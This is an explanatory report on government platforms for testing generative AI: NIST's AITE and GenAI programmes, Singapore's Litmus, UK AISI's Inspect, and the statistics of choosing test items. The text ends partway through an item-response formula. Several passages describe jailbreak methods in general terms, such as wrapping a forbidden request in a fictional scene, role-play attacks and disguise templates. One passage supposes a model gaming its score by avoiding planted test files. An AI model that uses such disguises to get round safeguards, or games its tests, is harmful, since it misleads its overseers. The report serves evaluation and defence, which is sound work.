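# Government-Run Platforms for Continuous Adversarial Testing of Generative AI

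## What a publicly run testing platform is

A publicly run testing platform is a permanent government facility that tests generative AI systems, which produce text, images or computer code on request, for the harm they could do. It has its own staff, tests and computers, and it tests systems both before and after their developers release them. Without one, a government has to rely on what developers report about their own products, or on one-off exercises such as a weekend event where volunteers try to make chatbots misbehave. Several governments have begun to build something more lasting. No known facility yet combines permanence, deliberate attacks, secret tests and published results, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on partial examples, one of them much older than chatbots.

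### The vocabulary of testing

Evaluation is the broadest term. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as measuring an AI system's performance or impact. For example, a hospital could evaluate a chatbot by asking it a hundred questions about drug doses and counting the dangerous answers. Each question, together with the rule for scoring the answer, is a test item.

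A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for comparing models, such as five hundred algebra problems with an answer key. Not everyone uses the term this way. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), ten governments' testing bodies, writing together as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, call the set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run". They note that other people call these a "benchmark" and an "evaluation", and that usage is clearer.

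In red-teaming, testers act as a system's opponents. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A tester who cannot get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison gas might ask instead for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains it to a student. If the chatbot then gives the explanation, the tester has found a flaw for the developer to fix.

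A testbed is the place, equipment and people used for such work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has a good example. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) describes a test network there with email, internet access and simulated users. Testers launched hundreds of attacks against it to see which commercial security tools would detect them.

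A release candidate is a finished or nearly finished model that its developer has not yet released, such as the version a company plans to put into its chatbot next month.

The remaining term, "active", covers three practices. First, an active evaluator queries the system directly instead of reading the developer's account of it. Under one clause of the 2023 order, by contrast, companies were told to send the government the results of their own red-teaming. Second, the evaluator uses earlier results to guide later tests. If the trick with the novel works, the evaluator tries variations on it. Third, the evaluator keeps monitoring the system after release, as drug regulators do with drugs. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which was discovered through a public database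 of adverse events and led to a changed dosage recommendation for young men. Statisticians use "active" more narrowly, for tests in which the results so far determine the next item, usually to get a reliable estimate from fewer items. A platform can do this too, but it is only one form of the second practice.

### One model's path through a platform

Suppose a company has finished Heron, an imaginary model that writes and runs code, and plans to release it in a month.

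The platform's staff first need access to the model, usually through an API, a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, used APIs to reach the applications in its ARIA pilot, according to NIST (2025). In the United States, the company must first agree to testing. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review within 30 days of a model's public release, down from 90 in an abandoned draft, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. Heron's developer agrees and opens two accounts. The first gives staff the model as customers will get it, with its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with harm. The second gives them the same model with the safeguards off. With only the first account, staff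 could not tell whether a model that doesn't break into a server is unable to do so or is held back by its safeguards.

Next, staff pick 800 tasks from the test bank, the platform's stock of test items. In each task, Heron must break into a copy of a small firm's server and fetch a planted file. The tasks are sequestered data, meaning that the platform has never given them to any developer. If the tasks or their solutions had been in Heron's training data, a problem known as contamination, a high score might show only that Heron had memorized them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, also uses sequestered data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

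The harness is the software that sends the tasks to Heron, gives it tools such as a command line, and records everything it does. Ready-made harnesses include Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Staff now spend some days on elicitation, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. They reword instructions, allow more computing time and see what helps, using 600 of the tasks and keeping 200 untouched for the final run. The International Network suggests reserving 20 to 30 per cent of tasks as a starting point, and lists tuning and reporting on the same tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

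Scoring is easy when a program can check whether Heron fetched the file. Heron fetches it in 60 of the 200 tasks with the safeguards off, and in 12, or 6 per cent, with them on and the testers disguising their requests. Because 200 tasks is a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 per cent, so the staff report that range along with the figure. If the tasks had called for written advice instead of a file, a second AI model would probably have graded the answers, and people would have graded a sample to check its accuracy.

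For containment, Heron has run throughout in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps its actions from affecting anything real. Staff check the sandbox again before they trust the score, because a leak endangers outsiders and also spoils the measurement, since a model that can reach the internet can look up the answer. So they read the transcripts, the full records of Heron's visible reasoning, messages and actions, and discount two "successes" in which Heron came across a solution file that somebody had left in the test folder.

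Finally, the staff write one or more reports. The developer gets transcripts of the successful attacks so it can repair the safeguards. Officials get an assessment of what Heron would add to a criminal's abilities. The public might get the scores and a description of the method, but not the tasks, so that the platform can reuse them. When someone posts a new way around Heron's safeguards after it goes on sale, the staff run the 200 tasks again using that technique.

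### The older model: testing faces

Every step of Heron's journey has a counterpart in NIST's testing of face recognition software, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. The work grew out of a 1990s programme called FERET, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* lists rounds in 2000, 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013 before the test became continuous. The 2006 round used images withheld from vendors. NIST has since split the programme in two and renamed it, without changing how vendors take part.

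*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the procedure. A vendor signs an agreement and sends NIST its software as a black box, a working program whose internals NIST does not need to see. NIST runs it on a few sample images to confirm that it gives the same outputs as on the vendor's machines, and then times it. NIST then runs the full test on photographs the vendor never receives and publishes a report. It reissues the report whenever another vendor's algorithm finishes, so that readers can compare them all. The software may not learn from the test images or contact any server. If NIST catches it trying to contact one, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. A vendor may submit only once every four months, which saves computing and slows down anyone who would use repeated scores to tune a product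 to the hidden images.

The results go back far enough to show a trend. *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) reports that, at a setting that let through one impostor in a thousand, the software wrongly rejected 79 of every 100 genuine matches in 1993, 54 in 1997, and an average of 20 in 2002. We can't credit the tests with all of this improvement, because the sets of images changed and the government was also paying for research at the time, but without the tests nobody could have measured the trend.

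A permanent program also let NIST study new questions with software and photographs it already had, whereas a one-off exercise would have had to start from nothing. In a 2019 study, it compared error rates across demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that accuracy differed widely between groups for most of the algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. During the pandemic, its staff digitally added masks to existing photographs, and by the end of November 2020 they had results for 152 algorithms. Vendors have good reason to take part because many public and private contracts assume or require a NIST result, as Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains.

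### What does not carry over to chatbots and agents

NIST can score a face recognition algorithm easily because the algorithm outputs a number and NIST knows whether the two photographs show the same person. A chatbot's answer is harder to score because it may be a page of advice, and whether that advice is harmful depends on who asked and what they do with it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the fact that developers build these systems for no particular use, which makes it hard for evaluators to specify what to measure. The same question can also produce different answers on different days. Some differences remain even when the model's random variation is set to zero, for instance because of how the provider's computers group requests together, so a single run of each item is weak evidence. Agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with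 tools, are harder still to test because they can reach a bad result in many ways, and a scoring rule may cover only some of them.

Chatbot tests also face adversaries who adapt. Most of NIST's photographs are ordinary portraits, which don't change to get past the software. One track does test whether software can spot morphs, which are doctored images that blend faces. People who want a chatbot's help with a crime try again after failing and share what works, so a model that passed in March may fail in April without having changed. Begoli and colleagues likewise conclude that tests of security software need continual updating because attackers keep inventing methods.

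The hardest part of NIST's face programme to reproduce for chatbots is testing software as a black box in NIST's own building. Most leading chatbots run only on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The face programme forbids software to contact a server, but testing these chatbots requires it. Each secret test item therefore passes through machines belonging to the company being tested, which could keep a copy. The evaluator must also trust that the model it reaches is the one customers will get, and the International Network warns that different providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the files needed to run them. A government can run these models on its own machines and keep its test items secret, though it may set a model up badly and measure a weakened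 version.

### The first plans for an AI testbed

The idea that NIST could test AI in general, as it tests face recognition, predates the chatbot boom. In January 2022, Huang's *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* proposed a federal testbed at NIST for AI systems that agencies buy to serve the public, such as software that identifies people who qualify for benefits. Each agency would submit a packet describing the model, its purpose and its training data. A team of engineers, lawyers and anthropologists, among others, would decide case by case how to test it, because Huang thought a uniform test could not fit such different uses. The team would then issue a report card covering results, likely malfunctions and how to monitor the system in use. NIST's face recognition tests instead use the same procedure for everyone, which makes their scores comparable. Any platform for generative AI has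 to balance fitting tests to each use against keeping scores comparable.

Huang's plan covered only what the government bought, but the executive order of October 2023 went further. It gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to help ensure that testing environments were available, and told the Energy Department to plan testbeds and tools for judging whether AI could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. In its summary of the task, NIST promised environments for studying the effects of both individual and collective behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Six months later, the new administration's AI Action Plan again called for investment in testbeds, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. By August 2026 the National Science Foundation had funded "AI-ready testbeds" in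 farming, transport and other fields, as Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports. Those testbeds serve particular industries and differ considerably from a facility that attacks release candidates.

### Why a government might run one, and why it might not

The plainest reason for a government to run the tests is neutrality. Begoli and colleagues interviewed a few dozen security companies about their products and found that salesmanship clouded the discussion, so they tested competing tools side by side in the laboratory. A developer testing its own model before release has the same interest in the result, with more money at stake. Governments also have knowledge that private testers lack. Judging whether a chatbot's advice on a nuclear device would work requires knowing the right answer, and most people who know it hold security clearances. A company may also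 show an agency bound by secrecy rules an unreleased model that it would keep from a university. Public money matters too, because testing is expensive. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues put the cost of running one academic benchmark suite on 30 models in 2022 at $38,000 in fees plus 20,000 hours on specialised chips, even though two companies let the testers use their models free.

But the civil service pays far less than AI companies offer people with the same skills, and a platform without such people will have weak tests. Governments are also slow. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reports that even the well-established face programme stopped for a time in 2025 while NIST upgraded its systems. A pause like that does little harm when vendors submit every four months, but it could use up the whole testing period for a model that a company plans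 to release in 30 days.

Better pay and faster computers would not resolve the objection about political control. A government that tests models before release gains power over the companies that make them. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, welcomed the voluntary testing in the June 2026 order but told CyberScoop that the order should not become a mechanism for punishment by the administration. The neutrality that makes a public tester attractive depends on who is in office and what the law lets them do with the results.

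## How existing government platforms are designed

Four government projects take different approaches to testing AI. NIST's AITE scores models on hidden data, while in NIST's GenAI, teams of developers try to fool one another's software. Singapore's Litmus tests the government's own chatbots, and Britain's Inspect is a testing harness that anyone can download. Nearly all the evidence about these projects comes from the agencies that built them, which describe their procedures in detail but say much less about what the testing has found.

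### AITE

NIST launched AITE in July 2026 and intends to run it indefinitely, as it does the face recognition tests. Like those tests, AITE keeps its data hidden and publishes the scores, but outsiders supply the tests as well as the software. NIST's road map (NIST, 2026) sets out two tracks, in which data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. For instance, a hospital with ten thousand labelled scans could find out which leading model reads them best without running the test itself or giving the scans to an AI company. The developers would learn how their models compare with their rivals' on data that none of them could have trained on.

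Accepting datasets from outside organisations helps NIST work towards its eventual goal of hundreds of tests in many fields. It would struggle to hire enough physicists, geneticists and police officers to write them all. But an organisation that supplied a dataset and also entered a model would know the answers to its own test, so someone has to check for this.

Anyone who accepts the programme's rules may take part, with any model that can connect to NIST's API. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. This is fair to entrants but ignores risk, so a model about to go on sale to millions of people would wait behind a student project submitted the day before. NIST is more selective about tests, and in the early phases it will choose data providers by how easily it can add their test and how much good the test might do.

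According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency protects what it receives as controlled unclassified information, a federal label for material that is not secret but that agencies must still guard. Under the road map, the finished programme would also be secure enough to hold operational data that already carries this label, such as, perhaps, a police force's camera footage.

In each of the first three tests, a model looks at pictures and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the tests' sizes. In the quantum science test, the model is given 641 pieces of a chart that physicists use to tune quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons. For each piece, it must give the probabilities of two dots, one dot and no dots. In the genomics test, it is given 10,000 pictures of short stretches of the human genome, each with a list of variants reported there,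 and must determine whether the whole list is correct. In the public-safety test, it is given 3,000 sets of three video frames and must determine whether each set shows an emergency.

In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* still listed only one model, "Example Model 1", an open-source model released in autumn 2025. No other results had come to light by early December. The model did badly, with an average error rate of 0.56 on the genomics test (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 0.57). That measure gives equal weight to accepting wrong lists and rejecting right ones, so a coin toss would score about 0.5. On the quantum test, the model's mean squared error was 0.27. If NIST averages the error over the three probabilities, a program that always answered one third for each, whatever the picture, would score 0.22 or lower.

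The public-safety score of 0.069 looks good, since lower is better. It weights missed emergencies and false alarms differently, so we can't read it as a 7 per cent error rate. Its interval runs from 0.031 to 0.104, so another model would have to do much better or worse before anyone could tell the two apart. NIST reports the interval and plans to do so for every model on the leaderboard. We can learn little about AI in general from the scores, so NIST presumably ran the example to show that the testing process works.

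The road map has four phases. In the first, NIST will take very few new tests and models while it learns to work with outsiders. In the second, it will add a small number, mainly for variety, and in the third, a large number. The fourth is open-ended growth. None of the phases has a date, because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many people want to take part. NIST also warns against expecting scores on the current tests to hold for new data or tasks, though some generalising might become possible with many more tests.

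AITE is not an adversarial risk test, because nobody in any of its three tests tries to make a model misbehave. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* calls it a vehicle for "AI model safety analysis", but NIST's own description is about performance, and the "public safety" in the third test means emergencies caught on camera. A model could top all three leaderboards and still tell anyone who asked how to make nerve gas. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST publishes the name of every organisation that submits one, so a company that expects a poor score has a good reason not to take part.

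A data provider could perhaps bring a risk test to AITE, such as a thousand disguised requests for dangerous advice, where the right answer is to refuse. This would be useful, and developers would find it hard to prepare for those particular requests because the data is hidden. But a fixed list can't adapt as a red-teamer does.

### NIST GenAI

The NIST division behind AITE also runs GenAI, according to NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (GenAI)* (2025). GenAI does have adversaries, though NIST recruits them from outside. Teams called generators build systems whose writing should pass for a person's, and teams called discriminators, or detectors, build systems to catch it. GenAI has both because, if NIST tested detectors on the same machine-written articles every year, the detectors' scores could keep rising even as the detectors fell behind the AI systems people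 were actually using.

Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, describe the first trial, which NIST launched in April 2024. One topic is enough to show how a round works:

1. NIST gives each generator team about 25 news articles on the topic. The team's system must summarise them, without human help, in at most 250 words, for an analyst who has a decision to make.
2. The team uploads the summary. NIST's software rejects it if it is too long, screens it for abusive language, and runs a standard detector on it, so that the team gets an early idea of how well it passes.
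3. NIST mixes the machine summaries with four that people wrote on the same topic. It sends the mixture to the detector teams without the original articles.
4. Each detector gives every summary a number from 0 to 1. A higher number means that a machine is more likely to have written it.
5. NIST scores the answers and puts the results on leaderboards. Both sides can then improve their systems before the next round.

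The main score is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine summary a higher number than a randomly chosen human one (counting a tie as half), so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC depends only on the order of the numbers, so a detector can score 1 even if its numbers are poor estimates of probability. For example, a detector that gives every machine summary 0.02 and every human summary 0.01 has an AUC of 1, but someone who read those numbers as probabilities would conclude that people almost certainly wrote each summary.

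NIST therefore also calculates Brier scores, which measure how far the numbers are from the truth. If *p* is the detector's number, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² for a machine summary and *p*² for a human one. NIST averages the two kinds separately. The detector in the example has an average penalty of 0.96 on machine summaries, where 1 is the worst possible.

In the pilot, 172 people or organisations registered, but only 6 generator teams and 11 detector teams took part. In the first round, detectors were tested on summaries that NIST had made with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tests included the generator teams' summaries from the second round on. *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* (Lee and Iyer, 2025) calculates how often the detectors won. A detector beat a generator if its AUC against that generator was above 0.5 and its average penalty on that generator's summaries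 was below 0.25.

| Round | Machine summaries | Human summaries | Detector teams | Detector entries | Detector wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 50 | 52% |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 137 | 56% |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 6, plus NIST | 161 | 76% |

Iyer and colleagues take the rising scores as a sign that the detectors generally improved. They may well be right, but the scores could also have risen for other reasons. Five of the 11 detector teams had left by the third round, and the weaker teams may have been more likely to leave. The test set changed each round, but 530 of the 1,683 summaries in the third round had already appeared in the second. Teams could also enter almost as often as they liked and see a score each time, which could have helped them tune their detectors to the test. One company made 92 of the 161 entries in the last round. NIST's face programme guards against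 this kind of tuning with its four-month limit.

The rule for a win is also flawed, because it ignores the penalty on human writing. A detector that gave machine summaries 0.91 and human ones 0.90 would win every contest while classifying every human summary as machine-written. Lee and Iyer noticed one entry that gave every summary a score of 1, and they say that NIST will have to remove such entries before drawing conclusions.

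The best evidence for the detectors comes from a company that entered only one system per round, so it can't have tuned that system by trying dozens of versions. In the third round, the system had an AUC of about 0.997 against more than twenty generator entries, and its average penalty on human writing was only 0.006. Another detector had an AUC of 0.008 against a particular generator, so it rated nearly all of the machine's summaries as more human than the ones people wrote. It had evidently picked up a real difference but scored it in the wrong direction. A buyer would therefore need to know which detector and which generator were involved, and the overall win rate would help little.

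The pilot also covered only news summaries, and it assumed that each text was written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. This left out mixed texts, such as a student's essay tidied up by a chatbot. GPT-3.5 was too limited to take in the articles for 18 of the 45 topics. Lee and Iyer wanted more of the leading developers to take part, and they describe their figures as descriptive statistics that may not carry over to real use.

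The 2026 text challenge moves closer to testing for harm. It adds a third kind of team, the prompters, who write instructions for the generators' models. NIST's *GenAI* asks them for one set of instructions that produces accurate text and another that produces false or misleading text that the public would believe. Detectors must now also predict what share of the public would believe each text. A high score for a prompter would show that a model can write persuasive falsehoods on request, which is a risk, unlike writing a good news summary.

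NIST's GenAI has a permanent home and its own software, but so far it has tested intermittently, with more than twenty months between text rounds. The last entries for the pilot came in on 27 January 2025, and in October 2026 NIST was still saying that entries for a dry run of the new text challenge would open soon. By then, a challenge on watermarks in AI-made images was under way, and others on images and audio were planned.

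### Litmus

Unlike NIST's two programmes, which test other people's technology, Litmus, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech Singapore), tests the government's own. It covers both the underlying models and the applications that agencies build on them, according to *Responsible AI* (2025) from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP).

An application can be less safe than the model inside it, and testing the model alone would not reveal this. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing grants will typically take a company's model, write instructions for it, connect it to a store of documents and add filters. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which connecting a model to documents or making small changes to its instructions made it less safe. Further training, even on harmless data, could also weaken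 a model's safeguards.

Goh and colleagues, most of whom work at GovTech Singapore, tried their method on two public-facing chatbots before building Litmus. They first listed three kinds of output that could cause problems for a government in particular: offensive or harmful content, specialist advice that the chatbot isn't qualified to give, and political content. A company might not care much about political content, but a state chatbot that seems to favour one party would damage trust in the civil service. The list changes with the application. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology has to talk about medical matters, so it would skip the tests for medical advice.

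They then collected 1,600 basic prompts and put them through attack templates, which are standard ways of disguising a forbidden request. This produced another 33,600 prompts, 21 for each basic one. They treated each chatbot as a black box, as NIST does with face recognition software, and had a second AI model judge whether the chatbot had refused. The safety score is the percentage of answers that were safe.

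Refusal is easier to measure than harm, but a chatbot can fail a refusal test without saying anything harmful. Goh and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that handles refunds. If a customer mentions self-harm, the chatbot might reply kindly and sensibly, and the test could still count that as a failure because the organisation wants it to avoid the subject for fear of liability. The score therefore partly measures compliance with the organisation's policy. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score but be useless, so Goh and colleagues want usefulness tested separately. They also warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that a poor one need not rule out release if, for example, users have to log in first.

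From the start, they wanted only a rough idea of how a chatbot copes with simple or common attacks from an average or reasonably knowledgeable user, not from a determined expert.

Litmus turns this one-off trial into a service. GovTech Singapore's *How It Works* lists four kinds of test, the three from the pilot's list and security tests in which the attacker uses role-play to get the chatbot to break its rules. The service can run them automatically whenever programmers save a change to the code or put a new version into use, according to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap*. If someone rewrites the housing chatbot's instructions and it starts giving medical advice, the team could know before the new version reaches the public. Teams get a centrally approved set of baseline tests and can add their own.

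Of the four projects, GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* comes closest to continuous testing, but it is small and was still labelled a "proof of concept" in November 2026. Singapore has been looking for ways to automate more of this work. In a four-month trial with Google, agencies used AI agents to test the safety of chatbots in various languages and formats. The agents saved much manual work but made some errors, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026).

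Litmus results go to the team building the application. Agencies are probably more willing to use it because their unfinished products aren't judged in public, but citizens have to rely on the government's account of the results. GovTech Singapore does publish a separate comparison of models, the *Responsible AI Bench*. One of its tests gives each model 50 hostile prompts, partly in Singlish, the local form of English, across four imagined uses. A refusal rate of 88 per cent puts a model in the top third, while 84 per cent puts it in the bottom third. Even if each model answered all 50 prompts in all four settings, the margin of error on a score of 86 per cent would be nearly five points either way, so a model's rank may partly reflect chance.

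### Inspect

UK AISI's Inspect is only the software for running tests. It has no queue of models or leaderboard, and it gives a government no power to make anyone take part. A test in Inspect has a dataset of items, a solver that sets out what the model has to do with each item, and a scorer that marks the result. For the imaginary Heron, the dataset would hold the 200 break-in tasks. The solver would give Heron a command line and let it work, and the scorer would check whether Heron had fetched the planted file. To test a rival model, staff would keep all three parts and connect Inspect to the other company's API.

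The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* supports multi-turn conversations, tool use, and grading by a second AI model. Users can add other features, such as new elicitation techniques, as separate packages. The institute says the software comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists coding, reasoning, knowledge and tool use among the areas Inspect can measure, and mentions a viewer for the results.

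With a shared harness, a small country's testing body doesn't have to spend its first year writing its own, and outsiders can check a published test by repeating it. But developers can also see the ready-made evaluations, so the test items can end up in training data. Testers can avoid this by loading secret items into the public software.

Even with a common harness, two laboratories can get different scores on the same evaluation because one put more effort into elicitation. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes how UK AISI has been working on this problem with the EvalEval Coalition, a research group.

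### The four compared

| | AITE | NIST GenAI | Litmus | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it tests** | Models that developers volunteer, so far on reading images | Text generators and detectors in the 2024 pilot; prompters and image watermarks added in 2026 | Singapore government applications and the models under them | Any model the user connects |
| **Who chooses the tests** | Data providers propose them and NIST selects | NIST sets the task; rival teams supply the machine text | GovTech Singapore sets a baseline; application teams add their own | Whoever runs it |
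| **Secret tests?** | Yes | Partly: detector teams see the texts but not who wrote them | Internal to the government, with some published examples | Ready-made ones are public; users can load secret ones |
| **Adversarial?** | No | Yes, generators against detectors | Yes, with simple or common attacks | Depends on the test |
| **Does it recur?** | Continuous by design; one example model so far | In rounds, with long gaps | At each change to the code, or on a schedule | Whenever someone runs it |
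| **Who sees results** | The public, with names | The public; the pilot report gives teams code numbers | The team building the application | Whoever runs it, unless they publish |

The table has no row for the dangerous flaws each project has caught, because documents like these don't contain that information. Goh and colleagues come closest, writing that their pilot revealed risks early enough for the teams to address them before release, but their description of the pilot doesn't include what the risks were or how the two chatbots scored. A platform could follow its published procedure exactly and still miss the most important flaw.

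One way to check whether a platform catches flaws is to plant some. Singapore's trial with Google did this for a simpler task, checking government websites. Staff put in dead pages, filler text and wrong addresses before the agent started, and the agent found them. Someone could test a risk-testing platform the same way by giving its testers a chatbot with a known weakness, without telling them what it is, and seeing whether they find it. Comparing the problems a platform reported before a release with those users ran into afterwards would also help. In describing these four projects, the agencies report no trial of either kind for dangerous behaviour.

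## Choosing which tests to run and when to stop

A model will receive far more kinds of request after its release than any platform can try beforehand, so staff have to choose which tests to run and when to stop. Statisticians developed many of the methods for making these choices long ago, for school exams and factory inspections, and researchers are now adapting them to AI. These methods can greatly reduce the computing needed, but some make it easier to miss a rare failure, which may be the most important result of a safety test.

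### From a feared harm to a test item

Before a program can score a worry like "Heron might help criminals", somebody has to decide which criminals, what help, and what would count as evidence. In August 2026 NIST published a draft procedure for this, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation uses the framework to design its own assessment, rather than following a list of tests that every system must pass. In the assessment, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks". UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes Blocks as "targeted measurement domains", meaning the separate things the organisation wants to measure.

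Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the draft's four stages. For Heron, the imaginary coding model, they might go like this:

1. *Articulate and organize.* Staff write down what they need to know. Here, it is whether Heron, as customers will get it, would let someone with little skill steal records from a small firm.
2. *Define and construct.* They divide the question into Blocks, such as getting into a server, finding the valuable files and getting round the safeguards. They then write tasks and scoring rules for each, so that "Heron helps" becomes "Heron fetches the planted file".
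3. *Apply and measure.* They run the tasks.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* They work out what the scores can support. If every task used the same brand of server software, a low score tells them little about firms that use another.

A mistake in the second stage can undermine every later stage. A real thief might want only a password, and a rule that checks only for the planted file would record a stolen password as a harmless result. Marks reports that the draft also warns about Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. If a developer trained Heron to leave planted files alone, Heron would get a perfect score, but no firm would be safer. The draft therefore recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions.

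Tailoring the tests makes their scores hard to compare, which is also a problem with Huang's plan for a federal testbed. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. The draft illustrates the framework with an example NIST devised, which can show how the stages fit together but not that they lead to better tests.

### Hunting for failures and estimating how often they happen

Suppose the test bank grows to 10,000 items, each a disguised request for help with a crime, and staff have time to run 200. Heron fails an item if it helps. Staff flag 500 of the items as risky because earlier models failed on similar ones.

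How they should use the 200 tests depends on their goal. To give the developer as many failures as possible to repair, they should concentrate on the flagged items and, whenever Heron fails one, try similar items. But an official deciding on Heron's release may want to know how often it fails across the whole bank, and the failure rate on tests chosen to find failures will be much higher than that.

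Suppose staff pick 100 flagged items and 100 unflagged items at random, and Heron fails 30 of the flagged items and 1 of the unflagged ones. Its raw failure rate is 31 in 200, or 15.5 per cent. This overstates its failure rate across the whole bank, because flagged items make up half of the tests but only a twentieth of the bank. Weighting each group by its share of the bank gives 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.45 per cent. This counts each failure on a flagged item as 0.1 of a failure and each failure on an unflagged item as 1.9.

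The weighted estimate is unbiased but imprecise. The single failure among the unflagged items contributes 0.95 of the 2.45 points. If Heron had passed that item, the estimate would have been 1.5 per cent, and one more failure in the same group would have made it 3.4. The standard error is about 0.97 points, only slightly below the 1.09 that staff would get by picking 200 items at random from the whole bank. Testing about 39 flagged items and 161 others would have reduced the error to 0.83, but would have given the developer only about 13 failures to study. Even with weighting, staff must therefore trade the precision of the estimate against the number of failures they find.

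Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a correction that works even if the tester changes strategy after every result. At each step, the tester assigns every remaining item a probability of coming next and draws one at random. Let *N* be the size of the bank, *M* the number of tests, *m* the item's place in the order and *q* the probability with which the tester drew it. The result then gets the weight

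*v* = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1]

and the estimate is the average of the weighted results. If the tester favours no item, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and every weight is 1. Favouring an item raises its *q* and so lowers its weight. If the tester gives the flagged items half the probability on the first draw from Heron's bank, the formula gives a flagged item a weight of 0.12 and any other item 1.88, close to the 0.1 and 1.9 of the simpler sum.

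The draw has to be random, because if staff always run the item they suspect most, every other item has a *q* of zero, and no weight can correct for the missing results.

Ideally, *q* would be proportional to the loss on each item, which here is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A single test would then give the exact failure rate, but setting *q* that way requires already knowing the rate. Kossen and colleagues instead predict the losses with a second model, called a surrogate, which they can retrain as results come in. They advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate unless computing power is very limited, because its predictions would repeat its own errors and so couldn't show where it is confidently wrong.

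In their experiments, which included image classifiers, active testing estimated the error more precisely than random choice did with the same number of labelled items. But a classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, whereas a small change of wording can determine whether a chatbot gives harmful help. A surrogate trained on last month's attacks may assign a very low probability to the one that works next month. The estimate would still be unbiased, but a rare failure with a huge weight could make it very inaccurate.

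Sometimes grading costs more than running the items. An AI grader is cheap but makes mistakes, and a chemist who can tell whether a recipe would work is expensive. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of weighting here. The AI grades every answer, and the expert regrades a random selection. Answers that the AI is more likely to have misgraded have a higher chance of being selected, and the most doubtful ones always are. If an answer had a one-in-ten chance of going to the expert and the expert changes its grade, the correction counts ten times, to stand for similar answers that the expert didn't check.

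They also work out how much checking is worth paying for. If the expert checks a fixed share of answers, the best share is

√[(*c*/*C*) × *E*/(*V* − *E*)]

where *c* and *C* are the costs of an AI grade and an expert grade, *E* is the AI grader's mean squared error and *V* is the variance of the expert's grades. Take a model that fails 10 per cent of items, so that *V* is 0.09, and an AI grader that gets 3 per cent of grades wrong and costs a fiftieth as much as the expert. The expert should check 10 per cent of the answers.

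The calculation gives a very different result for a rare failure. At Heron's rate of 2.45 per cent, *V* is about 0.024, which is less than the grader's error of 0.03, so the rule is to ignore the AI grader and have the expert grade everything. Roughly speaking, an AI grader is useful only if it is wrong less often than the model fails. The exception is when its mistakes cluster in answers that staff can identify as doubtful, in which case it can still save money. But Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a "cold-start" problem: at the beginning of a test, nobody has the data to know where the grader goes wrong.

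### Matching the items to the model

If staff want to place a model on a scale of ability, they can borrow from school exams. Item response theory assumes that each model has an ability, *θ*, and that each item has a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. The probability that the model succeeds is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

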